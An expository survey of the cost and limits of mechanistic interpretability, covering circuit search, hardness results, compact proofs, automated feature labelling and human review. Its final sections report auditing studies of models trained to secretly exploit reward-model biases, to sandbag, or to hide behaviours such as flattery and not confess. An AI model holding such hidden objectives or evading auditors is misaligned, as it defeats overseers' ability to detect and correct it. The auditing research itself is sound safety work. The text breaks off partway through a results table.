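Each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads can be in a circuit or not, so there are 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, possible circuits of heads. Testing a billion of them per second would take about 7 × 10²⁶ years. Showing by exhaustive testing that no circuit with fewer than 26 heads works would still require about 8 × 10²⁷ tests.

Weaker guarantees take far fewer tests. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe four grades of minimality with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The network has six components and outputs 1 if an odd number of them equal 1:

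- v₁ copies x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁, so they cancel.
- v₄ and v₅ both equal 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ, so they cancel too.
- v₆ is always 0.

The network therefore always outputs x₂. The table gives a circuit of each grade and the number of tests needed to find one among 144 heads.

| Grade | Guarantee | Toy circuit | Tests for 144 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing one known component breaks it | v₁ to v₅ | about 8 |
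| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | up to about 10,000 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ | 144, under a condition explained below |
| Smallest | no working circuit has fewer components | v₁ | up to 2¹⁴⁴ |

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes only about eight tests. The researcher puts the heads in any order. A circuit with none of the heads fails and a circuit with all of them works, so at some point in the order, adding one more head turns a failing circuit into a working one. Each test halves the range in which that head can lie. The resulting circuit may still contain many heads that do nothing.

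The toy network also shows why local minimality can mislead. Removing v₁, v₂ or v₃ alone breaks the circuit, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which works by itself.

Trying to remove each head once, in turn, gives a subset-minimal circuit if adding heads never breaks a working circuit. Real circuits can violate this condition. For example, if a circuit counts as working when its gap is at most 0.2, Wang and colleagues' smaller circuit works but the full 26-head circuit that contains it does not. Hadad and colleagues proved that the condition holds for certain stricter tests, which cover a continuous range of inputs and replacement values.

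Under the same condition, researchers can sometimes prove that a circuit is the smallest without trying all the others. If switching off a group of heads breaks the model, every working circuit must contain at least one head from that group. A working circuit must therefore be at least as large as the smallest set that includes a head from every such group, and one of exactly that size is the smallest possible. Hadad and colleagues looked for groups of up to three components in small image-recognition networks, and some of their circuits matched this minimum size. Checking every group of up to three among 144 heads would take about 498,000 tests.

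### What the hardness results mean

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of circuit discovery are NP-hard for MLPs. An algorithm might still avoid trying every circuit, but no known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

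It is NP-hard to find, for a single input, a set of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network. It is also NP-hard to find a small set of neurons that changes the output when ablated, or a small set that carries the answer from one input to another when patched. Accepting a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest does not make the problem easy, and neither does looking only for small circuits in shallow networks. There are 481 million ways to choose just five attention heads out of 144.

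Checking that a circuit is correct on every input is harder than checking it on one. A single run is enough to check a proposed circuit on one input, but checking it on all inputs requires searching for an input on which it fails. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set fail on other inputs.

These worst-case results imply that no fast algorithm is likely to work on every network, including networks built to make their circuits hard to find. A trained network may have regularities that make its circuits easier to find. The single-input problem can also be translated into Boolean satisfiability, another NP-hard problem, and existing programs solve many practical cases of it quickly.

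Discovery methods also get useful results by solving an easier problem. Adolfi and colleagues proved that quasi-minimal circuits can be found quickly, and they point out that ACDC, which cuts one connection at a time, is well suited to finding them. They think this explains both ACDC's successes and the unnecessary parts in its circuits. They doubt that finding circuits in trained networks is much easier than in the worst case, because different methods and settings have produced such different circuits.

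### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

The most direct way to prove that a network works is to run it on every input. This is impossible for GPT-2 small, which has about 10⁶⁶ possible inputs of 14 tokens. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* whether understanding a network's mechanism allows a shorter proof.

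"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 tiny transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer, with one attention head and no MLP. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, and running a model on all of them takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. Five numbers would give 64 times as many inputs, and ten would give about 10¹⁸.

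The researchers then worked out how the models do it. The head pays more attention to larger numbers, and each step up multiplies the attention by about 3.4. It then copies what it attends to. Its output is a weighted average of the numbers' contributions, so a mixture of two wrong numbers cannot push the model further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone.

The proof can therefore replace a sequence such as 3, 17, 40, 12 with simpler ones such as 3, 3, 40, 12 and 17, 17, 40, 12. Each simpler sequence keeps the largest and last numbers and fills the other positions with a single number from the original. If the model is right on all the simpler versions, it must be right on the original. This leaves fewer than a million cases, and reusing intermediate results makes each one quick to check.

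| Proof | FLOPs | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Check only pairs of numbers, using the full explanation | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the errors | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third takes about a sixteenth of the second's computation but loses another 25 points. It bounds different parts of the calculation separately and assumes that their worst cases occur together, even where that is impossible. With other crude bounds, the guaranteed accuracy fell to 0.0003 percent, although the models were right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

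A tighter bound also indicates a better explanation. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for models whose attention more closely fitted the explanation that larger numbers get more attention. The human work was reusable, since the same proof strategies applied to all 151 models, and the researchers tested the technique on 604 more with other sequence lengths.

Gross and colleagues expect small errors to be the main obstacle in larger networks. An explanation of a network never fits it exactly, and a proof has to assume that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. Even in their one-layer models, approximating each attention matrix separately produced an error bound orders of magnitude above the real error, which made the guarantee useless. If the bound overstated the error by another factor of ten at each of 12 layers, the final bound would be a trillion times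 too large.

### Networks that turn into programs

Another approach is to restrict the network so that its computation can be written out as code. In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained transformers that can be converted into Python programs, then used a solver to search for inputs on which the programs fail.

One program had to report, for each symbol in a list, how many different symbols appear as often as it does. There were six possible symbols, and each list's size includes a start marker, so there are 46,656 possible lists of size 7. The solver took 5,923 seconds, or about 100 minutes, to check this size and found no error. At size 8, it had not finished after eight hours. The researchers then ran the program on all 279,936 lists of that size and again found no error. Running every list was practical here, but the number of lists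 grows sixfold with each added symbol, and there are about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ lists of 20 symbols.

Checking every possible input found mistakes that sampling missed. Another program, which counts how often each value appears, got every test example right but failed on a list of seven 4s. It counted the 4s correctly but answered six, because no training example had required the answer seven. A random list of seven symbols has a 1 in 46,656 chance of repeating a single value throughout. A second model with the same architecture failed on 42 of 335,922 possible inputs. After the researchers added training examples with large counts, five retrained models answered every possible input correctly.

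Readable code still took expert time to understand. Two programs that rank values by frequency were each more than 2,000 lines long. The researchers could trace why the programs gave particular wrong answers but did not recover the full algorithm.

### Guarantees for larger models

Software called a verifier can check a continuous range of inputs at once by calculating limits on the network's output over that range. Hadad and colleagues used one to find circuits that stay faithful for every image within a small distance of a given set. On small photographs, this took an average of 2,971 seconds per circuit, about 13,000 times as long as testing on sampled images. The circuits found with the verifier had 19 components on average, compared with 16 for those found by sampling. Fewer than half of the circuits found by sampling stayed faithful over the whole range.

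Verifiers remain limited to small networks. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies how attention behaves near a single input, and its largest multi-layer demonstration used a synthetic four-layer transformer.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) checked a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small by first changing the model. He replaced its attention and activation functions with simpler ones and removed its normalisation steps, which together raised its prediction loss from 3.134 to 3.206. He then replaced the attention heads he needed with short programs. In the resulting model, a circuit with three connections chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. A solver took 67 seconds to check this circuit on 1,280 prompts.

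Running the circuit on 1,280 prompts would show whether it gives the right answers. The solver also proves that no change to the final activations, up to a small fixed size, would alter those answers. The guarantee applies only to the rebuilt model and those prompts. A related task, closing square or curly brackets, needs the same algorithm with different symbols, but Somani found no exact circuit for it smaller than the full set of 144 heads.

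If a circuit is made of dictionary features, those features must also describe the model reliably. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. On average across layers, only about 11 of the 20 stayed the same in GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, compared with about 17 or 18 in Gemma 2 2B's.

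They also used a verifier to bound the error of SAEs and transcoders over whole ranges of paraphrases. The verifier could not handle a full language model, so they checked each layer separately, on a range estimated from sampled activations. At layer 6 of GPT-2, retraining the SAE with the verifier's bounds in the loss cut the error bound by about 90 percent, but the verifier could still guarantee stability for only two or three of the top 20 features. GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction for 21 percent of the single-word swaps, so some of the instability comes from the model and not the SAE.

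## Labelling millions of features with language models

People can read a circuit built from dictionary features only if the features are labelled. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million live features. At one minute each, labelling them would take one person about a century of full-time work, so researchers have language models write the labels. Language models also check the labels, because many are wrong, and checking takes much more computing power than writing.

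### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) set the pattern at OpenAI with *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which covered every neuron in GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, the procedure has three steps:

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 reads passages that activate the neuron, along with the strength of the activation at each token, and writes a short description.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 reads the description and a set of passages without the activations, and predicts how active the neuron is at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
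3. **Score.** A program computes the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3 percent, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. The method also worked less well on larger models.

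Simulation is expensive because it needs a prediction for every token. In the cheaper version, the prompt lists the passage with a blank after each token, and one forward pass gives the probability of each number from 0 to 10 at every blank. The predicted activation is the average of those numbers, weighted by their probabilities:

predicted activation = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 10 × p(10)

This requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to tokens in the prompt, which the companies selling the leading closed models do not provide. With those models, the simulator has to write out its predictions token by token.

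### Detection and fuzzing

A feature is inactive on almost every token, so a label mostly has to predict whether the feature is active, not how strongly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduces tests based on this idea that take less computing power. In detection, a language model reads the label and five passages, and predicts whether each passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, a program marks some tokens in each passage, and the language model judges whether the marked tokens fit the label.

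Researchers often summarise the answers as balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct examples accepted + share of incorrect examples rejected)

Guessing scores 0.5 on both detection and fuzzing. The two tests catch different mistakes. A label that picks the right passages but the wrong word in them can still score well on detection, while a label that names the right word but ignores its context can sometimes score well on fuzzing.

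Paulo and colleagues estimated the price of each method using 100 passages of 32 tokens per feature. The table converts their figures to prices per million features.

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $5,880 | $55,000 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $6,760 | $62,000 |
| Simulation, one pass | 104,900 | $36,000 | $315,000 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $187,000 | $2.2 million |

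Most of the input is repeated instructions and worked examples. For detection, these make up 11,900 of the 17,000 tokens, so using a provider that charges less for repeated text would cut the bill further. Using fewer passages also lowers the price proportionally. In July 2024, EleutherAI, the research group behind the same work, estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. However, it assumed only five passages per score in its cost table.

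Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing labels costs $200 per million features when Llama 3.1 70B reads 40 activating passages for each feature. That looks low, because 40 passages contain 1,280 tokens, which would cost about $440 per million features at the price implied by the table. Even at $440, checking a label by detection costs at least 13 times as much as writing it.

### A bill for 34 million features

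Prices have fallen since 2024. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, October 2026) reported a price of $0.042 per million input tokens for Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text. At that price, detection with 100 passages costs $58 per 100,000 features, a tenth of the Llama estimate. In a fuzzing test on 50 features, Jev was about as accurate as Llama 70B and somewhat less accurate than two of Google's Gemini models.

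Detection at this price would cost about $19,500 for a dictionary with 34 million live features. Jev cannot write labels, so a language model would have to write them, for another $6,700 to $14,600. The total would be $26,000 to $34,000, or about a tenth of a cent per feature. For Anthropic's 12 million live features, the total would be $9,000 to $12,000. Simulating all 34 million features with Jev would cost $312,000 with yes-or-no answers and about $746,000 with a ten-point scale.

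Training such a dictionary costs more than labelling and scoring its features. The earlier example took 6.6 × 10²² FLOPs to train, or about 37,000 GPU-hours on H100s at half their peak speed. Labels and detection scores for every feature would cost less than a dollar per GPU-hour of training.

This cost estimate excludes the search for passages that activate each feature. Paulo and colleagues ran their dictionaries over 10 million tokens. On average, 15 percent of the features in the 131,000-feature dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B never activated, and another 15 percent activated at most 200 times. Finding 40 passages for a feature that activates once in 12 million tokens takes about 480 million tokens of text. In the example, running the encoder on that much text would take about 73 GPU-hours, and finding passages for scoring would add to that.

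Researchers can also train their own smaller models to write labels. The research lab Transluce did this for neurons, according to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025). Transluce generated several descriptions of each neuron from different sets of passages, kept the best-scoring ones, and used them to train versions of Llama with 8 billion parameters to write and simulate descriptions. A model of that size needs about a ninth as much computation per token as one with 70 billion parameters.

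Simulation can still take a lot of computing time with a small model. Chen ran an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a simulator on one H200 GPU, and it took 2 hours and 10 minutes to process 11,590 passages. At that speed, simulating 34 million features on ten passages each would take about 63,000 GPU-hours, more than training the dictionary. The GPU was busy only 4.6 percent of the time because the software handled the output probabilities on the CPU. Better code could eliminate most of the 63,000 hours.

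### Why precision is expensive

A label can have low recall or low precision. Recall is the share of the feature's activations that the label predicts, and precision is the share of the label's predicted activations that occur. The standard example of low precision involves a neuron, found during OpenAI's project, that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Gao and colleagues point out that a description covering every "stop" gets a high simulation score, although it is much too broad.

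Recall is easy to test because researchers already have a list of passages that activate the feature. Testing precision requires passages that fit the label but do not activate the feature, and random text contains very few of them. Suppose one passage in 10,000 contains "stop", and the feature activates on a tenth of those and on no others. If the test uses 50 activating passages and 50 random non-activating ones, there is about a 0.5 percent chance that any of the random passages contains "stop". A scorer that answers correctly will therefore almost always give the label "the word stop" a perfect score, although the label's precision is 10 percent.

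Finding ten counterexamples by reading random passages would take about 111,000 passages. Even at Jev's price, this would cost 64 cents per feature, or about $22 million for 34 million features. A text search would find the word "stop" almost for free, but it would not find passages that fit a label such as "polite disagreement". Random reading would take even more passages per feature in wider dictionaries, because their features are more specific.

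Gao and colleagues called precision "extremely expensive" to evaluate with GPT-4 simulations and used a kind of description that takes less computation to test. Their program takes passages that activate a feature, cuts each one down to the shortest ending that still activates the feature, and tests which of the remaining tokens it can replace with a blank. This produces word patterns, such as "don't stop", that a computer can match against any amount of text without a language model. The patterns cannot express an abstract concept. One feature's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another's had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

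Another option is to have a language model write passages that fit the label, then check whether they activate the feature. EleutherAI tried this with ten passages per label and found that for many labels, none of the passages activated the feature. Either the labels left out important context or the language model wrote poor examples. The group also suggested drawing counterexamples from features with similar directions, since a good label for one feature should not fit passages that activate the other.

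Even highly scored labels in OpenAI's project were often imprecise. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the 0.6 percent of neurons that GPT-4 had rated as best explained. The descriptions had a precision of only 0.64 as predictions of when the neurons would activate.

### High scores from random networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether labelling scores show that a network has learned anything. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on both the original and randomised models. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

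The scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model, but the randomised versions scored noticeably lower in the smallest models. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random starting vector every time it appeared.

A randomised network has not learned any concepts, but it still receives structured text. The same word tends to produce similar activations each time, so the SAE can find a feature that responds to that word, and its label is easy to write and confirm. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this by measuring how widely each feature's activations spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as expected if features become more abstract, while features in randomised models continued to respond to one or a few tokens.

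They recommend comparing every dictionary with one trained on a randomised model, and measuring both how well the features' labels score and how abstract the features are. The baseline requires training a second SAE, which doubles the training compute if both SAEs have the same width. Scoring the baseline takes only a sample of features, and fuzzing 100 features costs about 70 cents at the 2024 Llama price.

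### Scores that depend on the test

Chen found that some tests could be passed without reading the label. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for a GPT-2 SAE used 17-token excerpts as activating passages, cut so that the strongest activation usually fell on the ninth token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on 500 random features, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

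Neuronpedia had not kept the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. A rule that only counts the marks scored 0.969, and it does not depend on Chen's guess about their positions.

This does not show that the language models relied on the ninth-token rule, and they rarely followed it in the few examples where it gave the wrong answer. Chen also had Jev simulate 49 features on the stored excerpts and on passages cut at random positions. The average score was 0.478 on the stored excerpts and 0.331 on the randomly cut passages, but the ranking of the features stayed similar. The two sets also differed in length, so the cropping may not explain the whole difference.

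Chen's remedies add little computation when the researcher scores only a sample. One is to cut passages at random positions. Another is to score the same passages again with shuffled labels, which doubles the number of calls. Shuffling the labels lowered Jev's score on the random passages from 0.331 to 0.013, so most of the original score came from reading the labels.

Even a sound test can give unstable results for individual features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features at a time from SAEs on two models, varying the source of the text, the random choice of passages, the model that wrote the labels, and the wording of the labels. Together, these choices affected scores more than the type of SAE. For simulation on the smaller model, the random choice of passages accounted for 59 percent of the variation, and the type of SAE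 for less than 7 percent.

Detection was the most stable method. When the researchers reworded the labels, at least 82 percent of the variation in detection scores still reflected lasting differences between features, compared with at most 27 percent for fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues, however, had found that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, with a correlation of 0.69 over 81 labels. A score this sensitive to wording should not match human ratings so well, so the quality of a fuzzing test probably depends on the scoring model and on how the program marks the passages.

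Scores from every method changed substantially when a new set of passages was chosen at random. The ten features with the highest detection or simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores were much steadier, with detection on the smaller model between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text. A few hundred features are therefore enough to estimate the average quality of a dictionary's labels, but relying on any one label requires scoring it on several sets of passages and paying for each.

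### Judging features without labels

Researchers can sometimes compare dictionaries without labels. In the readability tests of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Claude judged which activating passages belonged together. A related test split each neuron's activations into groups. Claude read ten passages from each of two groups and decided which group another passage came from. With 60 trials for each of 50 neurons and seven ways of grouping, this took 21,000 calls. The test measures whether groups are distinct but doesn't identify what they mean, so it can't help someone search a dictionary for features about, for example, deception.

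When researchers only need broad categories, they can also have a model sort features instead of describing each one in full. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to sort features into types, such as general language and behaviour specific to reasoning models. The model received up to ten passages for each feature, along with the tokens that the feature makes more likely. The researchers noted in the prompt that 10 to 30 percent of features are typically uninterpretable, so that the model would not force every feature into a category.

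The tokens a feature promotes can explain it better than the passages that activate it. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that made the model produce words about reputation but had no simple pattern in its inputs, and its label's detection score was 0.6, only a little above chance. To find such features, they strengthened a feature, had the model generate text, and tested whether that text made the label more plausible to another language model. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so discarding them all would remove some that have a clear effect on the output.

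The model under study can also describe its own features. Paulo and colleagues cite a method that prompts the model for the meaning of a placeholder word and inserts the feature's direction into the residual stream at that word. The model then continues with a short piece of text related to the feature. This method needs no activating passages.

The same procedure can describe a whole activation without a dictionary, but the computation required then grows with the amount of text the model produces. EleutherAI's labels averaged about 30 tokens. At that length, describing the activation at one layer for every token of a 1,000-token answer means generating 30,000 tokens, and describing ten layers means generating 300,000. A dictionary label can be reused whenever its feature activates, while each of these descriptions applies to only one activation and must be checked separately.

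## What human experts can review: raters and audits

A person who spent one minute on each of the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would need about 560,000 hours, or 280 years of full-time work. The live features alone would take a century, and the dictionary covers only one layer of one model. A minute is barely enough to read a few of the passages that activate a feature. Circuits take longer, at one to two hours of expert time per attribution graph.

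Random sampling can show how readable a dictionary is on average, but it is a poor way to find a particular feature. If 10 of the 12 million live features were about deception, a random sample of 10,000 would have less than a 1 percent chance of including any of them.

### Searching for particular features

Templeton and colleagues wrote that their dictionaries had "too many features to inspect exhaustively", so they searched for the ones they wanted, mainly by writing a prompt about a concept and checking which features were most active on a particular token. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the strongest was the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", names of specific bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. An average token activates fewer than 300 features. At one minute per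 feature, reading all of them takes under five hours, and reading the top five takes five minutes.

The most active features on a prompt often reflect its grammar or punctuation instead of the concept being studied. The researchers therefore wrote several prompts about the concept, kept only the features active on all of them, and discarded any that were also active on contrasting prompts. For a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, the contrast was a picture of Taylor Swift, which removed features that respond to images in general. Sometimes Claude wrote the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good. To help find a feature for security vulnerabilities, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the features active in secure and vulnerable code.

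After finding an interesting feature, the researchers could look at its neighbours, the features with the most similar directions. They also ranked features by estimated effect on the output, which helped them find features that contribute to Claude's refusals of harmful requests.

Machine-written labels made these searches much faster, because a researcher could skim descriptions before reading any passages. But most searches start from a concept the researcher already has in mind, so they can miss a problem nobody thought of. Finding a feature also does not show that the model misbehaves. Templeton and colleagues cautioned, for example, that representing the concept of lying is different from lying.

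### Rating features by hand

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's earlier study of a one-layer transformer, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tested how readable features are to a person. One author scored features and neurons without knowing which were which. Neurons often look clear at their strongest activations and confusing at weaker ones, so the rater separately scored 11 equal intervals of each unit's activation range. A high score required a confident, specific explanation that fitted both the passages and the tokens the unit promotes.

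The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not guess what it represented. The median feature interval scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. They called the work labour intensive. It covered only 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, although the dictionary had 4,096 features. The result also depends on the judgement of one person, who had helped write the paper.

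A much larger study used paid participants to test whether the units of larger image models are easier to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, trained on 1 million to 400 million images. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new images would activate it more, so guessing would be right half the time.

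With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80 percent of the time for every model. None of the newer models was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the oldest, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. A larger model therefore gives reviewers more units to read without making each one easier to understand. Cammarata's finding that larger models learn narrower neurons suggests that individual units do get easier, but he studied language models and allowed a neuron to have related side meanings.

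The 80 percent accuracy also came from an easy test, in which one of the two new images was among the most activating in the whole dataset and the other was among the least. When the researchers used slightly less extreme images for two of the models, accuracy fell sharply. The participants had learned to recognise what activates a unit most strongly, but not how the unit behaves in general.

The study collected more than 130,000 responses, and its quality checks rejected over 40 percent of them. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units, with 30 people per unit, would cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing the 12 million live features of the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost about $43 million, assuming people can judge passages of text as quickly as photographs.

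### Disagreement and missing expertise

A larger budget buys more hours of reading, but the readers may disagree. For *From Input to Output* (2026), two people independently judged explanations of 40 features. They agreed on 92.5 percent of the features about whether the explanation was plausible. When they also had to label the type of relation involved, they agreed on only 70 percent. Some agreement happens by chance, which researchers correct for with Cohen's kappa:

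κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.83 for plausibility and 0.58 for the labels. Together with the raw agreement rates, these values imply that chance alone would have produced about 57 percent agreement on plausibility and 29 percent on the labels. If two people disagreed on 7.5 percent of 12 million features, 900,000 features would need a third reader.

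A language model can replace some of these readers for features of ordinary text. In *C²R* (2026), three people with high-school-level English read explanations of 30 features from Gemma 2 2B and each made 450 predictions about when the features would activate. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3 percent of the time.

Features about specialised subjects need specialist readers. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) tested features from a medical search system on five medical experts, who read a description of each feature and predicted whether it would activate on a given passage. Their averaged predictions were right for 27 of 30 passages. The test shows that experts can use good descriptions, but it doesn't show that most descriptions are good, because the researchers chose the 30 features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores.

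Raters sometimes need knowledge that nobody would think to ask for. Bricken and colleagues found three features that respond to Base64. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits, but the third seemed to follow no rule. It responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces, and this clue led to theinference that the feature responds to Base64 that contains readable text when decoded. Raters who did not know how to decode Base64 could have spent hours on the feature and still agreed on the label "random letters".

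A feature may also match no familiar concept. For example, a network could keep a running count that only its later layers use, and the passages that activate this feature might have nothing obvious in common. To understand it, someone would first have to work out the circuit it belongs to. Similarly, DeepMind's researchers could only roughly describe the signal that Chinchilla's attention heads use to pick an answer.

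### Seeing patterns that are not there

Readers can also agree on a pattern that has little to do with the model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT, an early Google language model. The top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described characters taking things out of bags and pockets. Each collection would have suggested a clear label that was wrong for the other two.

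To see how common this is, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set was random or made up of the sentences with the strongest activations. Two people judged each set.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets where both people found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Strongest activations of a neuron | 80% |
| Strongest activations along a random direction | 82% |
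| Random choice | 14% |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons because BERT gives sentences with similar meanings similar activations, so they form clusters. The ten sentences farthest along any direction are likely to come from the same cluster. People correctly notice that these sentences are alike, but it is a mistake to conclude that the direction represents what they share. Each text collection also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the top sentences come from a different cluster in each. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across four collections.

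Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn their directions through training, which should make them less arbitrary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by freezing part of an SAE at random values, or keeping its directions close to random ones, and training the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They did about equally well on a test of whether changing features edits the model's answers precisely (0.73 compared with 0.72). The partly random SAEs still learned something from the model's activations, so their readable features may reflect real regularities. But a feature that is easy to interpret, or even steers the model well, may not be a unit the model uses.

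In the same study, the researchers made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check directly which ones the SAEs had found. In the more realistic of two settings, the SAEs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent.

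*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares misleading interpretability results to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against rival explanations.

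Each safeguard takes more time. One is to show raters a random control without telling them. Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on a copy of their model with shuffled weights and could interpret only the features that responded to a single token. For SAEs the size of those in the study by Korznikov and colleagues, a control takes only about 12 hours on one A100 processor. Reading takes longer. If a person spent a minute on each of 11 activation intervals in each of four text collections, the 12 million live Claude features would take about 4,400 years instead of 100.

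### The hidden-objective game

Auditors have to find out whether something is wrong with the model, and what it is, but they do not have to read the whole dictionary to do so. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, describes a test of whether people can do this. One group of researchers trained a language model to secretly exploit biases in its scoring program, like the model that Lindsey and colleagues traced. Teams that did not know the objective then tried to discover it, using methods that included testing the model's behaviour, applying interpretability tools and searching its training data.

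*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the 2025 auditing game succeeded. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. An outside auditor who can query a model but cannot see its training data would be in the same position as that team. In another 2025 game, about models that deliberately underperform on tests, Sheshadri and colleagues report that querying the models was not enough to identify the underperforming ones.

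The game had only four teams, too few to show how much the interpretability tools contributed. Even for the success rate, three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent. Running the game with many more people is impractical because there are few experts to recruit, auditors vary in skill, and anyone who has learned the answer cannot play again.

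### Auditing agents

AI agents can play the same game as often as researchers like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gave an agent tools for chatting with the model, analysing its training data and reading its features. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. The researchers found that interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were key to winning. This is clearer evidence that interpretability helps than the human game provided.

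A single agent won 13 percent of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. If separate runs were independent, 17 of them would have about a 90 percent chance of including at least one right answer, but about 15 would be wrong, and someone would have to recognise a right one. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42 percent. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it may do worse on other models.

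AuditBench tests agents on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues created the models from Llama 3.3 70B and trained them not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote up to 25,000 tokens per investigation and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model it was investigating, and the researchers measured how much an extra tool helped.

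| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain-text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
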